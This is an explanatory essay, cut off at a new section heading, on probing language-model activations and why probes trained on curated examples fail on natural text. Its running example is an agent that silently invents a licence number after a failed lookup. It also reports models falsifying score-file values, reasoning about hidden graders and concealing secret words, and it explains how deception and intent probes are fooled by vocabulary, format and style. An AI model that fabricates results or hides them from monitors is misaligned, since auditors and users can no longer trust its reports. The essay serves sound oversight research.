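# Is the concept missing or only unread? Testing a language model's activations with probes carried from curated to natural text

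## Probes, activation readers and the problem of a reader that says nothing

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text, performs a long series of calculations on it and produces more text. Interpretability is the field that studies those calculations. Their intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of numbers. These carry information about the text so far and about what the model will write, but nobody can tell what that information is by looking at the numbers.

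Researchers use two kinds of tool to study a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that answers one question chosen in advance, such as whether a passage is in French. An activation reader, or reader, turns an activation into words. AI companies already use readers when they audit a model before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one such case. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used a reader to find episodes in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own output mentioned.

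An activation reader's output sometimes does not mention something that researchers had good reason to expect. Suppose a company asks a model for a contractor's licence number. The model calls the lookup tool, gets an error, and invents the number 48213 without mentioning the error. An auditor applies a reader to the activations at those digits. The output describes a business record, a five-digit identifier and a sentence about to end, but includes nothing about invention. The activations may contain no sign that the number is made up, or they may contain one that the reader failed to report.

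Bazzani and Mossing built 62 clerical tasks of this type, each impossible because some required information was missing. They kept only episodes in which Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, reliably invented the missing value over 24 attempts without disclosing that it had done so. Their reader's output revealed some of the inventions, with phrases such as "mock license records". The licence number above is an example of an invention it missed. Such misses matter in practice because, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a regulator who takes a reader's output for the model's true thoughts may treat a missing explanation as exoneration.

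### Activations, layers and token positions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which each layer in turn reads and adds to. According to the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the vector at the first layer encodes little more than the identity of the token, while at the last layer a single matrix turns it into scores for the next token. The layers in between add what the model has computed. An activation is the value of the vector at one layer for one token. In Qwen3-8B, each activation has 4,096 entries, and a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,600 activations, one per token at each of the 36 layers.

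A claim that a concept is "in the activations" therefore needs to specify a layer and a position. Bazzani and Mossing's basic reader takes one activation, from layer 24, at one position. In the licence example, information about the failed lookup might be strong at the end of the error message and weak at the digits, or it might peak at a layer the reader never receives. On several models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing's reader recovered the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

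### The linear probe

Most probes are linear. Given an activation h, a linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and w·h means multiplying each entry of h by the matching weight and adding up the results. A high score counts as "concept present". Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction h lies.

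The two common ways to find w both start from activations labelled positive (concept present) or negative (concept absent). The simpler one subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. For example, if activations have two entries and the averages are (2, 1) for positives and (0, 1) for negatives, then w = (2, 0). Setting b = −2 makes the score zero halfway between the averages. A new activation (1.5, 3) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 − 2 = 1, so the probe labels it positive. The second entry has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

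Logistic regression instead converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and finds the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. Examples that the probe gets wrong or nearly wrong affect the result most. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, some w will almost always fit the examples perfectly by chance, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights and test the probe on examples it was not trained on.

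Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three positives score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7. The positive scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

| | negative, 1.2 | negative, 0.1 | negative, −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, 2.1 | higher | higher | higher |
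| positive, 0.9 | lower | higher | higher |
| positive, 0.4 | lower | higher | higher |

The positive example scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Accuracy depends on the cut-off, but AUROC does not. With a cut-off at zero, the probe above labels four of six examples correctly. If we subtract 3 from every score, it labels every example "no" and its accuracy falls to one half, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested a reader that tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On a task of detecting flattery of the user in a model's written reasoning, its accuracy was 0.50 and its AUROC was 0.83.

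### How three kinds of reader produce words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes four or five short snippets describing it. The reconstructor produces a vector from those snippets alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They first train both models on text summaries that Claude wrote, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. They then train the two together to minimize the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's prose close to its initial style. The trained NLAs recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

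The objective doesn't reward truth or completeness. Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can hold enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what that activation does. In the licence number example, the verbalizer is rewarded for writing "this value is invented" only if the phrase helps the reconstructor produce a vector closer to the original activation.

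An activation oracle is a language model, usually a copy of the one under study, that answers plain-English questions about activations. In Anthropic's description of the method, the activations are added to the early processing of placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, before the question. The oracle is trained on three tasks: answering questions about how a model with a given hidden instruction will behave, answering yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, and predicting the text just before or after the token that an activation came from. It can often name the secret word of a model trained to hint at a word without stating it. But because the oracle is flexible, it might draw conclusions that the model did not. A model might represent several facts about a user without combining them into "this user is Irish", and the oracle might combine them itself, which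 a linear probe is much less able to do.

The Jacobian lens involves no training. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the activation would alter the model's final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones, then average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by that matrix, and then by the model's own output matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring entries are single tokens that the activation tends, across many contexts, to make the model produce now or later.

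A negative result takes a different form with each tool. An NLA omits the topic, an oracle answers "no" or something vague, and a lens ranks the relevant word far down its list. The lens can miss a property that the model is clearly using. In the Anthropic paper on the lens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given a passage whose next word has to be an adjective. The model supplies "unacceptable", but no token for "adjective" ranks near the top. When the model is asked what part of speech comes next, the token appears at three positions in the same passage. Activation readers do sometimes detect fabrication. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the word "manipulation" ranks high in the lens as Claude Opus 4.6 types falsified values into a score file. The lack of a reading about the licence number is therefore not simply due to the tools' limits.

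### Text inversion

A reader's mention of the concept can also mislead, because an activation carries a good deal of information about the words near its token. The reader can roughly reconstruct that text and answer from it, as anyone with the transcript would. Researchers call this text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, give the example of a passage that contains the words "modular arithmetic" shortly before a model changes its mind. An oracle that answers "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic" may have detected uncertainty, or it may have recovered those two words and guessed. Oracles get plenty of practice at recovering nearby words, since about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples ask for words before or after a position.

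To separate the two, Jakkli and his co-authors collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred both in runs where the model had a complete problem and in runs where the problem lacked a necessary fact. For 53 of the 54 fragments, the oracle gave the same classification in both kinds of run. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the input text from activations, answered from the rebuilt text alone, and matched the activation reader's performance on half of their tasks. NLAs are less prone to wholesale copying because the description is shorter than the text, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found whole sentences from the context in NLA output. An oracle can also ignore the activations and answer from its own general knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*,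 the conference version of the oracle study, illustrates this confound with questions on topics that Chinese models censor.

In the licence example, the error message is in the transcript. A reader that recovered "lookup failed" and then a number could infer that the number was invented, even if the model's state did not represent it as invented. A probe could use the same clue.

### Curated and naturalistic data

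Training a probe takes labelled examples, and the quickest way to get them is to write them. Curated data are examples written or selected to show a concept clearly, often in matched pairs. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of contrasting passages for each of 58 concepts. For the licence case, a curated set might pair transcripts that are identical up to the tool's reply. In one the tool returns a number and the clerk copies it, and in the other the tool fails and the clerk makes a number up.

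Naturalistic data are text or behaviour that nobody produced to display the concept. Bazzani and Mossing's test of whether a reader can reveal an author's age uses 901 ordinary blog posts. The equivalent for invented values would be logs of agents at work, labelled by someone who later checked each figure against the records. Bazzani and Mossing's 62 broken-tool tasks are only partly naturalistic, because the researchers staged the situation but the model fabricated the values on its own.

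An auditor cares about the logs, but labels are easy to get only for the curated pairs. The auditor can train a probe on the pairs and apply it unchanged to the logs, which is called transfer. If the probe identifies invented values in the logs better than a classifier given only the text, then the activations held information that was missing from the reader's output.

### Four causes of the silence

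Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations for information that never appears in a reader's descriptions. One is that the information is not in the activations. A model can produce the identifier 48213 the same way it produces any plausible continuation. The context calls for five digits, and the model supplies them without needing to mark them as invented. They suspect something similar in their test of whether a misleading hint had changed a model's answer, where neither longer training nor a better design improved the reader's score.

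The activations may also hold the information while the reader's training does not reward reporting it. A description has a limited length, so training favours the phrases that help most in rebuilding the vector. The Anthropic paper on the Jacobian lens estimates that the part of an activation most closely tied to what the model can put into words makes up no more than a tenth of the variance at any layer. An NLA that recovers 80 per cent of the variance could in principle miss that part entirely. Bazzani and Mossing saw some useful information fade from the descriptions during long training even as reconstruction kept improving. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training data can also cause gaps, since oracles trained on activations from a model that conceals a secret word can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

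Their remaining explanation is that training does reward reporting the information, but the reader has not yet learned to do it. The remedy is more or better training, and they point to tests on which scores were still rising late in training.

A fourth cause lies outside the reader, in how its descriptions are graded. Auditors seldom read thousands of descriptions by hand, and usually have a second language model grade them. In the broken-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scores each description from 0 to 10 for signs of fabrication, and only scores of 7 or more count. A description containing "placeholder-style record" might score 5 and be recorded as silence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood found that a model judge could miss even a telltale word he had planted in the descriptions.

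Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise another possibility that does not fit neatly into any of these. Activations may hold some information in a form that no description can express, as when a model cannot name its own hidden trigger although other techniques detect it. To an observer, this would look like a reader that never learns, however long it is trained.

A probe bypasses both the reader and the judge, so a probe that works on the clerk's real logs rules out the explanation that the information is absent. To find out which of the other explanations is right, an auditor has to reread the descriptions, train the reader for longer or change what its training rewards. A probe that fails on the logs is harder to interpret, because the information can be missing from one activation, from the whole transcript, or only from the directions a linear probe can find.

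## What it means for a concept to be absent from activations

An auditor who says that the clerk's activations contain no sign of the invented licence number could mean that no procedure, however powerful, could recover the fact from any of the activations, or only that a linear probe failed at one layer. The first claim is almost always false, and the second is often true for uninteresting reasons. A useful definition of absence has to be weaker than the first claim and stronger than the second.

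### The data-processing inequality

Under the strictest definition, which comes from Shannon's information theory, a label Y is absent from activations H when their mutual information I(Y;H) is zero. I(Y;H) is the average number of bits by which H reduces uncertainty about Y. For a yes-or-no label whose two values are equally likely, it ranges from 0 bits, when the activations are independent of the label, to 1 bit, when they determine it.

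A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text alone, so H = f(X), where X is the text and f is the model. The data-processing inequality says that computation cannot add information:

I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;X)

The two sides are equal when different texts always produce different activations. Some function then turns H back into X, so the inequality also holds with X and H swapped. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to BERT, an early language model. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors, and concluded that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do.

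Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of that assumption. If a standard transformer starts from random weights and trains for any finite number of steps, the probability that two different prompts give the same final vector at the last token is zero. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none that shared a vector. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations by trying candidate tokens at each position until the activation matches the observed one. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly.

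The clerk's transcript contains the failed lookup and a number that no tool supplied, so the label "invented" can be determined from the text. By this argument, the full set of activations also contains the label, whether or not the model registered that it was making the number up. The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights, so a label's presence in Shannon's sense is no evidence of what a model has computed.

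A single vector can still lack the information. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so the activations at the customer's request cannot contain information about a lookup that fails later. After the failure, the last vector identifies the whole text in principle, but the recovery algorithm needs the activations at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from one vector to future work. The vectors for different prompts can also be very close. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

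The text may also contain little information about the concept. A blog post does not determine its author's age, and no probe can extract more information than the post contains. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this limit the ceiling. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task that requires inferring how much the studies truly disagree. On noisier data, the variance explained by a probe for a quantity the task depends on fell from 64 to 40 per cent. The ceiling also fell, from 82 to 47 per cent, so most of the drop came from the data and not from the activations.

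### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) argues that information should be measured relative to a set V of allowed predictors. The paper uses the example of an intercepted message in code. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but anyone without the key learns nothing from it.

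Each predictor assigns a probability to the correct label and pays a penalty of −log₂ of that probability. Let L(Y) be the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve without the activations, and L(Y|H) the lowest with them. The usable information is

I_V(H→Y) = L(Y) − L(Y|H)

For a balanced yes-or-no label, the best prediction without activations gives each answer a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.15 bits, so the usable information is 0.85 bits. Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every possible function, but when V contains only linear probes, it measures the information a linear probe can extract.

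Processing can increase usable information, although the data-processing inequality rules out any increase in Shannon information. Decrypting a message, for example, makes it far more useful to a human reader, and a model's layers can likewise make a property easier for a probe to read. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes probes at each layer that predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. Their error is high in the early layers, falls through the middle third of the network and then levels off at around 80 tokens. Computation can also make a property harder to read. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that a word's identity is easy to decode in early layers and less accessible in later ones.

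### Information that a linear probe cannot read

The two definitions can disagree completely. Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b. Entry a is 1 if the tool found a licence and 0 if it did not. Entry b is 1 if the clerk tells the customer that a licence exists and 0 otherwise. The clerk's answer is false exactly when the entries differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR).

| a: tool found a licence | b: clerk reports a licence | Answer false? | max(0, a+b) − 2·max(0, a+b−1) |
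|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, the average activation is (0.5, 0.5) for both false and true answers, so subtracting the averages gives w = (0, 0). Logistic regression also ends with zero weights and gives every case a probability of one half. Both probes are right 50 per cent of the time, and the linear usable information is zero, although the activation completely determines the label. A network with two hidden units can compute the last column of the table and get every case right. If a later layer of the model computes that column and adds it to the activation, a linear probe on that layer will score 100 per cent.

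The hand-chosen linear rule "False if either entry is 1" gets three of the four cases right, yet any linear probe on this table has an AUROC of 0.5, so accuracy can make a linear rule look better than it is. The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* concerns experiments in which linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of unrelated properties of a sentence. One participant ran a similar test on another model and got over 90 per cent on each property but at most 75 per cent on their XOR, which the "either" rule achieves without computing XOR. Another suggested that a readable XOR could be a by-product, because the model may represent one property slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference.

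Garg revisited earlier probes of a model trained on Othello moves. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, below the 0.80 of a baseline that used only which player had placed each disc. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" or empty, relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 0.99. Both sets of labels describe the same board, and a disc's colour is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Researchers who had tried only the colour labels might have concluded that the model did not represent the board.

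One direction can also carry two concepts. A puzzle for interpretability students uses a small classifier that labels short texts for eight properties, such as whether they mention food or a country. In one layer, linear probes could read seven of the properties almost perfectly, but the probe for "country" had an AUROC of 0.49. A small network reached 0.99. The classifier encoded both food and country along the same direction. Positive positions indicated food, and positions near zero indicated a country. A text at +0.3 mentions both, one at −0.3 mentions only a country, one at +2 mentions only food, and one at −2 mentions neither. Texts with and without a country both average zero, so a linear probe can't separate them, but squaring the position recovers the label.

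Concepts that only a nonlinear probe can read seem to be the exception. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compares linear probes for social bias with small neural networks in 72 settings, each with 300 examples. The networks were typically slightly worse, and they beat the linear probes by more than 0.005 AUROC in only four settings. But flexible probes need more data, so if a nonlinear probe trained on a few hundred examples fails, that doesn't prove the concept is absent either. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe gained less than one percentage point over a linear one at the layers where information was easiest to read. At the first layer of one model it gained about six, which suggests a partly nonlinear encoding that later layers make linear.

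### Control tasks

Using the most powerful classifier available can mislead, because a powerful enough classifier could reconstruct the clerk's transcript from the activations and infer that the number was invented. It would succeed even on an untrained network, so the result would reflect the classifier's abilities, as it does when a reader reconstructs the text from the activations and answers from that.

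*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check on probes called selectivity. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. They then built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, so that "cat" might always have label 17. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

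A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was barely more accurate on parts of speech, and it could learn almost any labels. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

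Pimentel and colleagues object that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. Any probe's score gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so the best probe gives the tightest bound. That is correct under Shannon's definition, but their own theorem already gives the answer in that case. They end by urging researchers to study how easily information can be extracted, and a probe's ability to memorise matters for that question.

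Linear probes need controls as well. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden variables through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 output features, a linear probe recovered the variables as well as it did from a trained network. But in a wide network, the two variables explained roughly 20 per cent of the activations' variance without training, compared with 99 per cent after training with a penalty on large weights.

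Later work designs controls for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning, where success is more common at some positions than at others. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only which positions tend to succeed. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B. In the clerk's case, an auditor could give each tool a random label. If a probe learns those labels nearly as well as it learns "invented", it may only be recognising the tools that tend to break.

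### Five states of the clerk's invented number

These distinctions allow more exact descriptions of what an auditor might be facing when the reader's output does not mention the invention.

The model may never have computed the concept. In that case, no layer combined the failed lookup with the number to represent the number as made up. A strong classifier could still work out the answer from the text that the activations preserve, but a simple probe could find only clues in the wording.

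Alternatively, the model may have computed the concept, but a linear probe cannot read it at the chosen layer or position. The sign of invention may be at another token or layer, or it may take a nonlinear form. The choice of layer matters. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that in Gemma-2-2B, the score of a truthfulness probe rose most sharply in the middle of the network, while the scores for toxicity and sentiment rose most sharply later in the network.

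A concept can also be readable only when curated text makes it prominent. In a curated transcript, the clerk might write "I'll just put something plausible here" before the number. The activations then clearly represent that the clerk is inventing the number, and a probe can learn to detect this. In the company's real logs, the clerk types the number without comment, and the activations may hardly vary along the direction the probe learned. The probe's score is valid for the curated pairs, but it doesn't show that the probe works on the logs.

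In another state, a simple probe can identify invented numbers in the real logs, but the reader's descriptions omit them. The concept is unread in the full sense, and this is the only one of the five states that is clearly a failure of the reader.

Finally, the information may be readable even though the model doesn't use it. A probe might separate invented numbers from real ones because the activations differ slightly after an error, but that difference might not affect which digits the clerk types or whether it admits the failure. Palit and colleagues found that removing the features behind a toxicity probe's score usually left the model's next word unchanged. This state can overlap with the previous one, since a reader can omit information that the model also doesn't use.

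For an auditor to test a claim of absence, the claim must therefore specify the layer, the position, the classifiers allowed, the kind of text, and what the wording alone would reveal. An example is "A linear probe on layers 8 to 35 at the digits does no better on real logs than a classifier given the text." This could be true even if the concept is present in Shannon's sense, or is readable somewhere else in the transcript.

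### Facts about what the model would have done

Some labels concern events that do not appear in the transcript. In Bazzani and Mossing's hint test, Qwen3-8B received 31 multiple-choice questions. A small square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, the researchers removed the misleading square and ran the question again. If the answer changed, they labelled the model as influenced by the hint.

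If the model always gives its most probable answer, the original text determines this label, because one can compute it by deleting the square, running the model again and comparing the answers. The data-processing argument then implies that the activations contain the label in full. But extracting it could take as much computation as a second run of the whole model, which is far beyond a linear probe. As with an encrypted message, the activations hold complete Shannon information about the label but perhaps no usable information.

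The remaining-length probes show that a model can represent facts about its own behaviour before that behaviour occurs. But an answer's length is part of the current run, and tracking how close the answer is to its end is useful for writing it. Working out what the model would have answered to a prompt it never received is much less useful. A probe might still predict the label from facts about the actual run, such as how strongly the activations favoured the correct option despite the square. Its success would then depend on how closely those facts correlate with the result of the second run.

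The same applies to the clerk. The label for whether the number is invented differs from the label for whether the clerk would have admitted the failure if the customer had asked where the number came from. An auditor who trains a probe on the second label and gets a score near 0.5 has learned very little about the first.

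## Why a probe trained on curated examples fails on natural text

Suppose an auditor trains a probe on matched pairs of clerk transcripts, where the clerk invents a licence number in one transcript of each pair. The probe's AUROC is 0.97 on new pairs of the same type but 0.64 on the company's real logs. At least eight things could cause such a drop. One is that the model does not represent the invention in the logs. The others can all occur while the activations still hold a signal that a different probe or a better-labelled test would find.

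### How a shift in the data changes a probe's scores

Suppose the probe's scores form a bell curve for each class, with mean μ₁ for invented numbers, mean μ₀ for genuine ones, and the same standard deviation σ. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

To find the AUROC, draw one score from each curve and subtract the genuine one from the invented one. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation σ√2. The AUROC is the chance that the difference is positive:

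AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A d′ of 2.66 gives Φ(1.88) = 0.97, and a d′ of 0.5 gives Φ(0.35) = 0.64.

Natural text can change every score without changing d′. Real logs contain account codes, signatures and long email threads, which all affect the activations. If they add the same vector δ to the activations of invented and genuine numbers, every score changes by w·δ. Both score distributions then shift by the same amount, so the AUROC stays at 0.97, but a cut-off fixed on the curated pairs is in the wrong place. If both distributions shift up by two standard deviations, the old cut-off flags nearly every invented number but also 75 per cent of the genuine ones. The table assumes equal numbers of each class and a cut-off halfway between the two curated means.

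| What happens on the logs | d′ | AUROC | Accuracy at the old cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Both classes score 2σ higher | 2.66 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| The classes move closer together | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The classes swap order | −1.81 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

When both classes score higher, the auditor only needs a new cut-off, which can be set using a modest number of labelled logs. A fall in AUROC means d′ has fallen. Let Δ be the vector from the average genuine activation to the average invented one in the logs. The gap between the mean scores is w·Δ = |w||Δ|cos θ, where θ is the angle between the probe's direction w and Δ. So d′ can fall because invention shifts the activations less in the logs (a shorter Δ), because it shifts them in a direction further from w (a larger θ), or because the activations vary more along w for unrelated reasons (a larger σ).

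If θ exceeds 90 degrees, d′ is negative and the AUROC is below 0.5. The probe's scores are still informative, since reversing their sign turns an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90. A d′ of zero shows only that one direction, w, doesn't separate the classes.

### Words and sentence templates

People and language models tend to reuse the same words when they write examples of a concept. If every curated transcript with an invented number contains "lookup failed" and no other curated transcript does, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting failed lookups. In the logs, clerks often hit an error, retry and get the real number, and the probe will flag those cases too.

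*The Illusion of Intent* examines probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents. When the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models, which is a d′ below −1.8 by the formula above. The probes still carried some signal, since they usually ranked malicious requests below harmless ones, but they had mostly learned vocabulary.

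Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, isolated two such cues, trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using the last-layer activation at the end of each request. These classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate on new requests from the same datasets. But a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases also reached 84 to 100 per cent accuracy, usually above 95.

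They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On Llama-3.1-8B, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.5 to 20.6 per cent, as it labelled about four in five of the harmless rewrites harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same rewrites into different sentence forms, accuracy rose to 96.0 per cent. Probes also flagged as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

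Wang and colleagues' most striking results come from testing probes on a different dataset. A Llama-3.1-8B probe with 99.5 per cent accuracy on its own data flagged only 29.0 per cent of HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests. That figure depends on the cut-off and could result from all scores shifting downward. However, the same probe also flagged 14 per cent of new harmless requests. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with equal variance, these rates imply a d′ of about 0.5 and an AUROC of about 0.65, so a new cut-off would have helped only a little.

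Probes can also rely on format as a cue. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, which ordinary requests lack. With format and genre partly controlled, the probes responded mainly to the benchmark layout and failed on free-form prompts.

The usual fix is to write pairs of texts that differ in the concept and little else. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training on pairs of harmless and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary, and a small pilot found this more robust than standard training. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For a concept such as ambition, GPT-4o wrote one sentence with the concept and one without it, both following the structure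 of the same passage. The researchers then used a second prompt to label each sentence again and kept only pairs with opposite labels.

Templates remove differences in sentence structure but not all differences in words. In one pair, the ambitious speaker says "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and the other says "I need the followers to see this", so a probe could still learn to detect the words "aim" and "million". The probes were also tested on longer stories, but a language model wrote those too. In the clerk example, the equivalent fix is to add curated transcripts where a lookup fails and the clerk then finds the real number, so that an error message no longer predicts the label.

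### The instructions that produced the examples

Researchers can also get labelled activations without writing any examples, by giving the model the same text twice and changing only the instruction before it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied deception probes made this way. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", follows both. The probe learns to identify the instruction from the activations on the statement. The researchers leave out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe cannot learn whether the statement is true instead.

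They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, layer, statements and tokens, and measured how much each choice affected the AUROC. On Gemma 2 9B, the instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance, the layer 2.7, the statements 2.5 and the tokens 0.6. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent. So the direction w depends mostly on the wording of the two instructions, which will never appear in a company's logs.

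Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten sets of the model's own responses in scenarios involving deception. Probes trained with the standard instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, with a range of 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained on part of each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained a usable signal despite the low scores, although a probe trained and tested on one dataset can also exploit that dataset's quirks.

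Natarajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that "deception" covers several kinds of case. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about a software fault. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not. They suggest that the standard probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

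Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found the same split between kinds of deception. On Gemma 3 27B, probes for false answers to factual questions, deceptive role play and statements that contradict the model's beliefs each scored 1.00 on their own kind. The probe trained on false answers scored 0.460 on role play and 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the target kind lowered the average score across all transfers from 0.602 to 0.574.

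To fix this, Natarajan and colleagues took 16 types of deception from a 1991 classification, including bluffs, concealment and hoaxes, and wrote an instruction pair for each. Using the best pair for each test set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, closing about a third of the gap to probes trained on the test sets themselves. They chose those pairs after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper estimate. The best single pair, chosen in advance on separate examples, reached 0.721. In a fairer test on artificial scenarios with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types. An auditor looking for invented values should therefore write instructions about inventing values rather than about dishonesty in general.

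### Changes of style

An instruction to lie may make answers shorter, more hedged or more formal as well as false, and a probe can learn those side effects. Kumar tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training data paired honest and deliberately false answers to 1,000 factual questions. On unchanged data, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a five-year-old child or a robot. The average AUROC across styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more fully, which overwrites the cues that the probe relies on.

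Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data seemed to fix the problem. On the other four styles, which were not in the training data, the average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the probe failed because its training data was too narrow.

However, the two 27B experiments also used different layers. The score fell to 0.485 at layer 27, while the experiment with added styles used layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles. Added styles therefore account for an improvement of about 0.06, and the change of layer accounts for most of the rest. The auditor of the clerk's logs can apply both repairs with little effort, by rewriting the curated transcripts in several registers and testing every layer on styles left out of training, before concluding anything from a failure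 at one layer.

### Length and position

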